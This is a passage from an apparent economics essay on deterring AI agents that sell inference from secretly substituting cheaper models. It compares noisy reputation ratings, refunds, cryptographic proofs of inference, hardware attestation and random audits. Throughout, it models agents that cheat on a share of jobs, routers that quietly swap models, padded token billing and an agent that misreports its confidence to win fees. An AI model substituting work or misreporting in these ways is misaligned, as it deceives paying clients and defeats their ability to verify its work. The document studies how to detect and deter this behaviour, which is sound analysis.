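| Values spread smoothly over a range | 1 − δ | 1/T |
| Frequent exact ties | At most (1 − δ)·e^(−c/√(1 − δ)) | 1/T |

Ties help because, when two agents value the resource almost equally, the planner can punish one by choosing the other and lose almost nothing.

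In every row the average loss goes to zero without anyone verifying a report, as the case for reputation requires. The total loss can still grow, since a loss of 1/√T per round adds up to √T over T rounds, but it grows much more slowly than the number of jobs. These rates apply to agents' own benefits, so they carry over to a market for work only if the agent that most wants a job is also the one that would serve the client best.

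### Replacing the verification authority

Jurca and Faltings apply this reasoning to online services. They regard cryptographic schemes and trusted third parties that oversee every transaction as costly and prone to bottlenecks. They propose relying on client feedback instead, which raises the question of whether clients will report honestly.

In their scheme, a provider that delivers bad service can admit it and refund the client. If it claims the service was good, the client leaves feedback. A negative report damages the provider's reputation and costs the client a small fine, since one of the two must be lying. Their example is a pizza delivery that costs the provider 0.80, sells for 1.00 and is worth 2.00 to the client if it arrives on time. Even a careful driver is late 1% of the time. Clients can instead pay 1.20 at a reliable restaurant.

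Honest service and honest feedback form an equilibrium if δ, measured between orders from the same client, exceeds 0.84. The provider's strongest temptation is to hide an accident, rather than to skip the work. After a late delivery, the provider can keep 1.00 by denying it, but risks losing a client worth 0.19 per order, so the threshold is 1.00/1.19, or 0.84. With a daily discount factor of 0.996, a client who orders at least once every six weeks is valuable enough to keep the provider honest.

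There are also worse equilibria, in which the provider is sometimes late on purpose and clients still give it good feedback, perhaps because it threatens to refuse their future orders. Jurca and Faltings prove that at most 10% of reports can be false in this way in their example. A client gains 1.00 from each honest delivery and 0.80 at the restaurant, and each deliberate failure costs it 2.00, so it leaves if more than one order in ten goes wrong. In the running example, with a fully reliable competitor at 1.20, the same reasoning gives a limit of 25%. The limit depends on the client's alternatives, so stronger competition lowers it, but a longer future does not because the players' patience doesn't affect it.

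To rule out more of these equilibria, Jurca and Faltings reverse Fudenberg and Levine's argument by letting the client build a reputation for telling the truth. In one version of their example, a provider that believes 20% of clients always report honestly will deliver bad service at most three times to a client who keeps complaining. At 40%, it will do so at most once, and the share of false reports can fall well below 1%. Jurca and Faltings limit their claim to markets where the same clients keep returning, such as supply chains, and note that the scheme also needs lasting identities.

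### What future partners have to know

These arguments about substitution all assume that an agent's future partners receive some informative signal of its conduct. Klein and Leffler assume that customers share what they know at no cost. In the pizza example, the client can tell exactly whether the delivery was late. Fudenberg and colleagues assume much less, since their signals can be wrong as long as cheating changes their probabilities. Rationing requires no evidence about any single claim, but the platform still has to know how often such claims should be true.

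Sajja and colleagues' theorem explicitly assumes "public, deterministic monitoring", which reveals with certainty after each round whether either party broke the contract. That assumption fits a late pizza reasonably well, but a breach may go undetected when an agent delivers a fluent answer from a cheaper model than the one it promised.

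## The case that reputation leaves a permanent loss

Suppose evidence of cheating is noisy, each client buys only once, and clients can punish an agent only by refusing to hire it. Honest agents will sometimes get bad ratings, and clients have to punish them anyway, because an agent that expected forgiveness would have no reason to be honest. Each refused job wastes value, and in the basic model the waste per job stays the same no matter how patient the agent is.

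### The cost of false alarms

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) points out that short-run players do whatever is best for them in the present period, so a client that buys once will not accept a loss today to improve the agent's conduct tomorrow. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) shows that the best payoff a long-run player can get against such opponents is generally lower when they cannot see its actions. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) calculates how much lower it is in a game with the same structure as the running example.

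Suppose an honest job gets a bad rating with probability f = 0.05 and a substituted job with probability d = 0.50. Everyone sees each rating, and the price stays at 1.00. Let v be the highest average profit per job that the agent can earn in any equilibrium, with weight 1 − δ on the present job and δ on the future. Let L be the amount by which a bad rating lowers the agent's average future profit.

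1. An honest agent earns r now and risks L with probability f, so v = (1 − δ)r + δ(v − fL). After a good rating it can expect v again, but never more, because v is already the maximum.
2. An agent that substitutes once earns (1 − δ)(r + s) + δ(v − dL).
3. Honesty is at least as profitable if δ(d − f)L ≥ (1 − δ)s. The mildest punishment that works is L = (1 − δ)s/(δ(d − f)).
4. Putting this L into the first equation gives v = r − s·f/(d − f).

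The discount factor cancels out. In the example, v = 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.144, so false alarms reduce the agent's payoff by 0.056 per job.

If clients punish by not trading at all, the agent earns 0.20 when it trades honestly and nothing otherwise. An average of 0.144 then means trade stops for about 28% of discounted time. Each lost job means 0.70 of lost value, and the welfare loss averages 0.19 per job, counting the agent's costs.

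A simple suspension rule produces the same numbers for a very patient agent. After each bad rating, clients refuse the agent's next 7.7 jobs on average. An honest agent works 20 jobs between suspensions and earns 4.00, then misses 7.7 jobs, so it averages 0.144 over all 27.7 jobs. A cheating agent works only two jobs between suspensions and earns 1.40, which also averages 0.144 when the missed jobs are included. A shorter suspension would make cheating more profitable than honesty, and a longer one would make honest agents miss more jobs.

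The harshest punishment clients can give an agent is to refuse it forever, and this threat is strong enough only if δ, which measures patience, is at least about 0.885. Patience above that level makes the threat easier to carry out but doesn't make false alarms rarer.

| f | d | Smallest δ | Agent's best average profit | Trade stopped | Value lost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.200 | 0% | 0 |
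| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.843 | 0.190 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.171 | 15% | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.885 | 0.144 | 28% | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.909 | 0.100 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | none | 0 | 100% | 0.70 |

The first row has no loss, even though clients miss half of all substitutions. When f = 0, only cheats get bad ratings, so clients can threaten a harsh punishment that they never have to carry out. Missed cheating means that agents need to be more patient, whereas false alarms cause trade to be lost. In the last row, cheating is only 3.5 times as likely as honest work to produce a bad rating. The ratings still carry information, but at these prices that ratio is too low for any honest trade.

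The loss is smaller if clients buy the cheap model from a suspended agent instead of walking away. If the agent sells it openly at its cost of 0.30, the agent still earns nothing, but each job creates 0.40 of value, and the average loss falls from 0.19 to 0.083. A higher price also helps, because an agent with a larger margin loses more in each suspension, so fewer suspensions are enough to deter cheating. At a price of 1.10, trade stops for 19% of the time instead of 28%.

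### Finer or later evidence

The ceiling is below 0.20 whenever clients see a finite number of signals, each of which can follow honest work. It can approach 0.20 if signals are scores on a continuous scale and lower scores are ever stronger evidence of cheating. Clients can then ignore moderately bad scores and react only to terrible ones. Fudenberg and Levine trace this observation to work by James Mirrlees in 1974.

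Suppose an evaluator's scores follow a normal distribution, and substitution lowers the average score by one standard deviation. The table shows what happens when clients punish only scores below a cutoff, measured in standard deviations from the average for honest work.

| Cutoff | f | d | Smallest δ | Value lost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 50% | none | 0.70 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.969 | 0.29 |
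| −3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.993 | 0.11 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.9995 | 0.04 |

A patient agent can support the stricter cutoffs, so here the loss does shrink as δ approaches 1. But at a cutoff of −4, clients overlook more than 99.8% of substitutions and rely on a very rare punishment to deter the agent. They also have to trust that the bell curve is accurate that far from its center. If one job in a thousand had a corrupted file or server fault, terrible scores would be far more common than the curve predicts for honest work.

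Delaying the evidence also reduces the loss. The derivation assumes that everyone sees each rating immediately, but Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that players can sometimes do better if they learn the signals later, in batches. Suppose a platform releases ratings in pairs and clients punish only when both are bad. They then punish an honest agent once in 400 pairs, and a single substitution makes punishment ten times as likely. The punishment has to be 20 times as severe, which requires δ of about 0.992, but the average loss falls by half. Larger batches reduce the loss further but soon require enormous patience. With batches of three, the agent has to expect thousands of future jobs.

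Batching works only if the agent doesn't learn its first rating before it does the second job. If it knew the first was good, it could cheat on the second without risk. The permanent-loss result therefore applies to coarse ratings that the agent can see as they arrive, as in most public rating systems.

### Ratings in an online marketplace

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) finds the same ceiling in a model of eBay. In each period, a seller auctions one item to new buyers, collects payment and then decides whether to make an effort. The winner leaves a positive or negative rating, and the site shows how many of the seller's last N ratings were negative.

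Buyers in this model keep trading with a badly rated seller but pay less. In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negative ratings always makes an effort, and each negative rating makes it a little more likely to cheat. Buyers expect this and lower their bids, and the threat of lower bids keeps a seller with a clean record honest. The waste comes from cheating instead of refused trade, but the seller loses the same amount, s·f/(d − f) per period in the notation used here.

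Dellarocas describes these losses as small. In one numerical example, effort costs 1.00, good quality is worth 1.50, and bad outcomes occur in 10% of sales with effort and 100% without. A seller everyone could trust would earn 0.35 per sale. With ratings, according to the formula, the seller earns 0.11 less, a 32% reduction, and cheats on about a third of sales.

The ceiling is the same whether the site shows one rating, a thousand, or the full record in order. The journal version, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), relates the gap to the probability that cooperating sellers receive "unfair" bad ratings, which a longer list does not change. A single rating is enough only if it can lower the next price sufficiently. In the running example it can't, because a bad rating has to cost the agent 1.11, and the next job would be worth only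 0.80 less to a client even if substitution were certain.

Mistaken ratings and missing ratings have different effects. If clients press the wrong button 5% of the time, f rises from 0.05 to 0.095 while d stays at 0.50. The agent's false-alarm cost rises from 0.056 to 0.117 per job, and the welfare loss rises from 0.19 to 0.41. If half of dissatisfied clients leave no rating, and the site counts missing ratings as positive, f and d both fall by half. The ratio f/(d − f) and the welfare loss stay the same, although the agent has to be more patient. Dellarocas notes that eBay ignored missing ratings at the time and argues that counting them as positive would have made its system more efficient.

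### The most profitable reputation

The ceiling of 0.144 applies when clients know that the agent is an ordinary profit-seeker. If they think there is a small chance that it is incorruptible, a patient agent can do better, as it can under perfect monitoring. If clients initially put that chance at 1% and expect any other agent to cheat every time, about nine jobs done honestly raise it to 50%. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains why the time this takes doesn't depend on δ, so the profit lost during it has a negligible effect on a very patient agent's average. The agent's guaranteed average profit then approaches 0.20, which is above the ceiling.

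An agent can, however, earn more from a reputation for cheating some of the time than from one for honesty. A client buys at 1.00 as long as the chance of substitution is no more than 62.5%. An agent known to substitute at random on just under 62.5% of jobs would keep all its clients and earn 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.50, or about 0.51 per job, more than two and a half times the 0.20 an honest agent earns. Clients would gain almost nothing, and the welfare loss would be 0.625 × 0.30, or about 0.19 per job. This is close to the loss from false alarms, but it comes entirely from cheating because trade never stops.

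Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, prove that a very patient player's payoff approaches what it could earn by publicly committing to its favorite strategy. The result depends on the kinds of agent that clients consider possible:

- If they think the agent might be committed to substituting at random on slightly less than 62.5% of jobs, a patient ordinary agent earns close to 0.51 in every equilibrium.
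- If the only committed type they consider is an incorruptible one, the guarantee is close to 0.20. The agent may still earn more by cheating occasionally.
- If the only committed type they consider is one that always cheats, the theorem guarantees the agent nothing useful.

The theorem also requires that ratings reveal, over time, how often an agent substitutes. In the example they do, because an agent that substitutes on 60% of jobs gets bad ratings 32% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest agent.

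A type that cheats at a fixed random rate is quite ordinary for an agent that sells inference, though it may seem contrived for a human seller. The agent's operator can set a router to send a fixed share of requests to a cheaper model. The client's alternatives limit this cheating more than the client's beliefs do. A client that can buy the cheap model openly at 0.30 and gain 0.40 will leave an agent that substitutes it on more than 12.5% of jobs.

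### Reputations that fade

An ordinary agent cannot keep a reputation for incorruptibility forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002) prove that in every equilibrium, clients eventually learn that the agent is ordinary. The proof assumes that any rating can follow any action, that ratings reveal the agent's behavior in the long run, and that an ordinary agent would not behave incorruptibly without a reputation to protect.

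Suppose clients are 99.9% sure that the agent is incorruptible. If they expect an ordinary agent to cheat, each bad rating divides the odds by ten, so three in a row still leave about an even chance that the agent is incorruptible, which is enough for clients to keep buying. One substitution therefore does the agent almost no harm, so it cheats a little. But repeated cheating makes its ratings drift away from those of an incorruptible agent, and clients eventually notice. Perfect monitoring prevents this gradual loss of reputation, because a single substitution exposes the agent and the fear of exposure can last forever.

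Once clients know that the agent is ordinary, the ceiling of 0.144 applies again. A very patient agent still has a high average profit measured from the start, because it takes a long time to use up its reputation and the profitable early period dominates the average. But every later client deals with an agent that has lost its reputation. Cripps and colleagues argue that a planner who cares about those later clients should look at the long run.

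Even then, the agent's profit doesn't determine how much it cheats. Cripps and colleagues describe equilibria in which a seller earns the maximum while choosing high or low effort with equal probability in every period. The suspension rule above has the same weakness, because it makes honesty and cheating equally profitable. If the agent substitutes on 62.5% of the jobs it gets, it still earns 0.144, but clients gain nothing and the welfare loss rises from 0.19 to 0.56 per job.

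Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about the seller. Economists have modeled this by letting a seller's type change at random over time. In a market for agents, a change of operator or underlying model could make clients uncertain about a seller again.

### When reputation makes an honest agent act badly

In 2003, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a market where concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Motorists can't, and they see only which repairs earlier customers got. Some mechanics are crooks who always replace the engine.

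An honest mechanic who replaces an engine looks like a crook, even when the car needs a new one. If a few more replacements would drive customers away, the mechanic does a useless tune-up instead. Motorists foresee this and stay away, so the mechanic has no chance to build a better record. A patient mechanic will also give earlier customers useless tune-ups to avoid reaching that point. As patience increases, the mechanic's profit falls toward zero. An agent that decides whether a request needs an expensive model is in a similar position if clients suspect it of padding bills.

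*The Confidence Game* studies misreporting in a market where users also learn about an agent only by hiring it. For each task, the user can pay the agent a fee or do the work herself at a higher cost. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. Some agents always report honestly, while the rest try to maximize their fees. The user is unsure about both the agent's honesty and its ability.

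Honest reporting by the fee-seeking agents is never an equilibrium in this model. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would regard a failure after a confident report as bad luck. A fee-seeking agent would then exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't damage its reputation for honesty. When the user thinks that honest agents are a minority, an agent that expects to fail may instead understate its confidence so that the user rejects it and never sees the failure.

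The paper also calculates that its language-model agent's reports would destroy 68% of users' gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss, or 48% of the gains, comes from information the reports no longer contain, so even a user who knows exactly how the agent exaggerates can't recover it. If all agents are fee-seekers, a user should delegate only if at least 64% of them are highly able.

These results come from a two-period game, so they don't establish that the loss would persist in a long relationship. The user also has to pay the fee whether or not the task succeeds, and cannot limit how often the agent claims high confidence.

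### Records that pool many agents

A reputation can also fail because it covers too many agents. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, consider games in which no single player has much influence on the signals. They measure this influence with differential privacy, a condition used to protect individuals in a database. A signal satisfies it with parameters ε and γ if a change in one player's action can raise the probability of any event to at most e^ε times its original value, plus γ. When both parameters are small and the discount factor δ is fixed, in every equilibrium the players act in each period almost as if the game were played only once.

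Suppose a market publishes only the overall share of bad ratings among 100,000 agents, each of which does one job per period. A substitution by one agent raises that share by 0.00045 percentage points on average, while chance moves it by about 0.07 percentage points. The substitution can therefore change the probability of any collective punishment by at most about 0.26 percentage points. At δ = 0.99, the agent's future is worth no more than 69, even if it could cheat every client forever. Its expected loss from punishment is then at most 0.18, which is less than the 0.50 it saves by substituting, so it substitutes.

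The theorem applies when clients see only the average quality of a large pool, for instance when one brand distributes its jobs among thousands of subcontracted agents. For any fixed pool, sufficiently patient agents may still cooperate, but larger pools require more patience. The theorem doesn't apply when each agent has its own record, because the agent's conduct then changes its rating from 5% bad to 50% bad, however many other agents there are.

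### Moving value instead of destroying it

Defenders of reputation reply that clients can punish an agent with a temporary discount instead of refusing to trade. An honest agent would still average 0.144, but the 0.056 it gives up would go to clients, and every job would go ahead.

A long-run client can collect such a discount itself, but with short-run clients a platform has to enforce the lower price for whoever buys next. If clients can bid against one another for the agent's time, they will push the price back up to what honest work is worth, which removes the punishment. This is why Dellarocas's buyers lower their bids only when they expect worse service.

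Clients can also give the job to another agent. If rivals are equally good and have spare capacity, suspending one agent for 7.7 jobs moves the profit to them and wastes nothing. The loss of 0.19 therefore depends on clients being unable to replace the agent easily. In Dellarocas's market each seller has one item to sell per period, so a rival cannot make up for a sale that goes badly. Agents that sell inference can often take on extra work by renting more servers, so replacement is more realistic in that market unless only one agent has the necessary model or data.

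Refunds do not depend on future trade. If the agent returns the full price of 1.00 after a bad rating, substitution costs it an extra 0.45 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 it saves. Reputation has to offset only the remaining 0.05 gain, so trade stops about 4% of the time and the welfare loss falls from 0.19 to 0.026 per job. If the price is 1.11 and fully refundable, the loss disappears. An honest agent then keeps 1.06 on average, and clients never have to refuse it.

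This calculation assumes that a neutral test produces the rating. A client who could get its money back by complaining would complain about good work too, which would raise f to nearly 1. Jurca and Faltings avoid this by giving clients a refund only if the provider admits the failure. Honest failures then don't damage the provider's reputation.

Their scheme removes the loss only if the provider knows when it has failed. A delivery company eventually finds out that a package was late, but an agent that honestly ran the large model may not know that its answer was wrong. If it doesn't, it will deny the failure in good faith and receive a bad rating for honest work.

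## The case for proving every computation

A rating system can penalize an honest agent for a bad result. A cryptographic proof concerns only the computation, so an agent that ran the right model can prove it did, even when the answer is wrong. If clients pay only for work with a valid proof, agents earn nothing by substituting another model, and honest agents don't lose work to false suspicions of cheating.

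Newcomers would gain the most from proving their work. In the running example, an agent without a record can charge only 0.30 for its first job, but with proofs it could charge 1.00 from the start.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) researches such dealings between strangers. It announced its launch in November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency. In its main example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its company meets the specification, has a small carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. Human auditors handle such cases today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. It wants to bind data to its source and let agents prove statements about the data without disclosing it. It hypothesises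 that agents could then reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not.

CCTI also wants agents to be able to prove their reasoning. For an agent built on a language model, that starts with proving inference.

### From committed weights to a checked answer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its weights, the numbers fixed by training, with the numbers it receives from the layer before, called activations. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves inference one layer at a time:

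1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string computed by hashing all of them. Changing any weight would change the string.
2. The client sends an input and the provider runs the model. Between layers, the provider also commits to the activations, mixing in a random number so that the commitment reveals nothing about them.
3. For each layer, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights turn the layer's committed input into its committed output. It can work on all the layers in parallel.
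4. The client checks that the commitment to the weights belongs to the model it ordered and that every layer's proof is valid. It also checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the final output matches the answer it received.

A seller that ran a smaller model cannot complete the third step, because its weights don't match the commitment. Wang puts the chance of passing off a false result at about 3 × 10^(−37) for a 32-layer model. The client learns only that some weights matching the commitment produce this answer from this input.

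Anyone can check such a proof later without having the weights, so it also works when the client reaches the model through an intermediary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. If the client requires a proof for the original model, the routing service has to get one from a provider that ran that model.

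### Why some operations are expensive to prove

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the usual way to prove such sums. It takes n short rounds for a sum of 2^n terms, or about 20 for a million terms.

For example, let f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, and suppose the provider claims that the values of f add up to 10 over the four combinations of x and y in which each is 0 or 1.

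1. The provider adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 3 + 4x. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The client picks a random x, say 5. Since g(5) = 23, the provider now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 23.
3. The provider sends h(y) = 11 + y. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 23 and picks a random y, say 7, which gives h(7) = 18.
4. The client uses the commitment to check that f(5, 7) really is 18.

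A provider that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false g, such as 4 + 4x. At x = 5 this gives 24 instead of 23, so the provider has replaced one false claim with another, and the last false claim contradicts the commitment. The provider escapes detection only if the client happens to pick the point where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, and real systems choose from an enormous range of numbers, so this is very unlikely. In practice the provider derives the random numbers by hashing what it has already sent, so the client doesn't have to take part.

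Non-linear operations don't fit this pattern. A language model uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities and divides by square roots to keep its activations in range. Provers usually handle these functions with lookup tables. Wang's tables list 65,536 inputs with their outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table. A processor can compute an exponential in a few instructions, but the prover has to commit to the input and the output and then prove the lookup. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters.

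Rounding is another problem because models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order of additions and on which other requests the hardware is processing. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg replaces the model with an integer version. On a standard text collection, the integer version and the original have the same top choice for the next token at 86.3% of positions. For the two models tested, the integer versions' scores on two common benchmarks are within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'.

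The provider has to serve this integer version to its clients. If it serves the ordinary version instead, the two versions' outputs will sometimes differ, and an honest provider then won't be able to produce a proof (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). If clients treat a missing proof as cheating, this would bring back the false alarms that proofs are supposed to remove.

### Proving times in 2026

Wang has measured NanoZK only on small models. Proving one full layer of width 128 took 94 seconds on a CPU. For GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, Wang projects that proving would take about 14 minutes on a GPU and produce 83 KB of proofs. Checking them would take about six minutes on a single processor thread, much longer than running the model. The proofs would therefore be useful mainly when the client cannot get the weights to run the model itself.

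Other provers handle models of commercial size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes measurements of zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's prover, Sable, proves inference for complete replies from models with about 30 billion parameters. Solberg also describes how FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion of them for any one token.

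| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | Layer of width 128 | One layer | 94 s on a CPU | 5.7 KB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024-token window | About 9 s on one GPU, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

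By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the window. It doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers every token of the reply, including the decision to stop. But its proofs leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model. Solberg therefore intends the present version for open models and auditors who can handle very large proofs.

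Proving a job with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it on Solberg's integer engine. According to Song, proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the same prompt. The two baselines differ, so the ratios don't show which prover is more efficient. Song's own system leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged and proves a random sample of its steps. Even so, proving one reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 1,009 times as long as generating it.

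*The Deterministic Horizon* reports an overhead of 110 to 190 times per non-linear activation, but this figure cannot be used as the overhead for a whole job. It covers a single kind of operation, whereas the ratios for Sable and FlashProve cover whole jobs, which consist mostly of matrix products. Suppose non-linear operations make up 10% of a job and take 150 times as much work to prove as to run, while the other 90% takes 30 times as much. The overhead for the whole job is then 42 times. The mix also changes from job to job. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, the work needed to open the commitments to the fixed weights hardly changed between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the work needed to handle intermediate values grew.

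### Spending 80 to protect 0.70

In the running example, the job costs 0.80 and the trade creates a surplus of 0.70. A proof that costs 100 times as much as the job would cost 80. At Sable's ratio, it would still cost 33 to 40. Even a proof that cost no more than the job would cost more than the surplus it protects.

How cheap a proof has to be depends on what would happen in the market without it. The last row uses the ratings from the previous section, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% detection rate.

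| Without proofs | Value per job | Most a proof can cost | As a share of the job's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0.70 | 88% |
| Agents sell the cheap model openly | 0.40 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Patient agents work honestly under noisy ratings | 0.51 | 0.19 | 24% |

In a market where every job is proved, the only welfare loss is the cost of the proofs, which doesn't shrink as agents grow more patient. At today's costs, proving every job in the example would raise the permanent loss from 0.19 to at least 33.

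Better provers could change this. Sable's overhead would have to fall by a factor of about 50 for proofs to be better than no trade, and by 170 to 210 for them to be better than the ratings. Solberg calculates that zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, though part of that gap exists because zkLLM ran on an older GPU. Another improvement of the same size would make proving a job cost roughly as much as the job itself.

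The case for proofs is stronger when an answer is worth far more than the computing behind it. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which implies that running the model costs about 0.15 cents. If a client values a contract summary at $5, the proof costs little more than 1% of that. Wang has similar jobs in mind for NanoZK, such as medical, legal and regulatory decisions that can wait minutes for a proof.

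But reputation also works better on such jobs, because the client can pay the agent a larger margin. Suppose the client pays 10 cents for the $5 summary, and the agent would save 0.10 cents by substituting. With the same ratings as before, clients need to withhold only about 0.1% of an honest agent's jobs to deter substitution, which costs them an average of about 0.6 cents in lost value. Reputation therefore costs about a tenth as much as the proof, and it deters substitution even if the agent has only a 2% chance of another job.

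This calculation assumes that competition doesn't push the price down and that the agent's next client can read its record. If the two parties are strangers and the agent can discard its name afterward, cheating loses it no future business. Paying 6.4 cents for a proof is then a reasonable way to protect a $5 job. CCTI's focus on agents without a shared history is well chosen, at least for valuable deals.

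### Trusting the chip instead

Hardware attestation provides similar evidence with much less computation. ARIA describes it as proof that genuine hardware is running specified software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the operator is not supposed to be able to read. When the operator loads a program, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with this key. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the software it expects, which can include the model's weights.

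The chip runs the model in the ordinary way, so it doesn't need a separate proving computation. If attestation added 5% to the cost of a job, that would be 0.04 in the running example, well below the 0.19 lost to noisy ratings. A newcomer could also use it from the first job.

In return, the client has to trust the hardware. According to Song, this means trusting the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power use. The operator, who gains by cheating, often has physical access to the machine, and researchers have broken such hardware's protections. Anyone who extracts a signing key can attest to work the chip never did, until the vendor finds out and withdraws the key. Attestation also ties providers to particular chips.

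### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the client still has to know which model the commitment represents. If the model is open, anyone can check this by downloading the weights and recomputing the commitment. The client of a closed model has to trust the provider, which could commit to a small model, advertise it as a large one and still produce a valid proof for every job.

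The client and the provider also have to agree on everything else that affects the answer. Song lists several ways a provider can save money without changing the weights, including a cheaper hidden prompt, a truncated context and a smaller reasoning budget. A proof rules these out only if the commitment covers the settings as well as the weights.

The inputs can also be false. Song's system does not guarantee that external tools return true information, so an agent can correctly run the right model on a false search result. CCTI's suppliers face the same problem with physical records. A cryptographic signature can show that a carbon reading came from a particular meter and that nobody altered it later, but it cannot show that the meter was on the right chimney.

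A correct computation can also produce a bad answer. The client's value of 1.50 for honest work is an average over good and bad answers, and a proof guarantees only that the client's answer came from the model with that average.

Proofs address only some kinds of misreporting. They can settle a dispute over usage, since a Sable proof specifies the exact sequence of tokens that the model produced. The seller that billed four tokens for "Damascus" could not prove more than two. Proofs of inference do not stop an agent from overstating its competence and winning a job it should not have, which is why Guo's theorem pairs proofs with a payment rule for honest reporting.

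A different kind of proof could help show that an agent is competent. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations zkLLMPoT covers took 131 seconds for one 512-token input. An agent could prove its test results once and reuse them for many clients, so proving would add little computation per job. The results would still be poor predictors of performance on jobs that differ from the test.

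### The mathematics behind the guarantee

Even proving only that a particular computation took place depends on unproved mathematical assumptions. NanoZK is secure only if nobody can efficiently solve the discrete logarithm problem on the elliptic curve it uses, or find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem. Sable relies on hash functions instead, and Xia and colleagues regard such systems as plausibly safe against quantum computers.

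Software errors are a separate risk. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to verify that its protocol is sound, but they have only tested the programs that implement it.

If a seller learned to forge proofs, through a mathematical advance or a software error, it could substitute worse work on every job. Clients who relied on proofs alone would not detect this, but clients who also kept ratings might notice that the quality had dropped.

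## The case for occasional checks backed by reputation or deposits

Producing a cryptographic proof can take a hundred times as much computation as the job it covers. The prospect of checks on a few jobs may be enough to keep an agent honest on all of them, if failing a check means losing future business or forfeiting a deposit.

### How often to check

Suppose a platform picks a fraction a of jobs at random and runs each one again on the model the client ordered. Assume for now that these checks never make mistakes and that clients abandon an agent for good once it fails one. An agent that substitutes on a single job saves s but, with probability a, loses all its later margins, which are worth δr/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

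a × δr/(1 − δ) ≥ s, or equivalently a ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δr).

The table applies this to the running example, where s is 0.50 and r is 0.20. Re-running a job costs 0.80, and a proof costs 100 times that.

| δ | Audit rate that deters | Cost per job of re-running | Cost per job of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 83% | 0.67 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.22 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 13% | 0.11 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 0.02 | 2.02 |
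| 0.999 | 0.25% | 0.002 | 0.20 |

As agents become more patient, the audit rate and the cost of auditing both tend to zero. Nobody cheats and clients never refuse an honest agent, so the welfare loss also disappears in the limit. Once the discount factor δ exceeds about 0.91, auditing by re-running jobs costs less than the 0.19 per job that the market loses under noisy ratings. Cryptographic proofs are a poor choice for these checks because even at δ = 0.99 they would cost almost three times the surplus of 0.70. They are useful mainly when only the seller has the model and a re-run is impossible.

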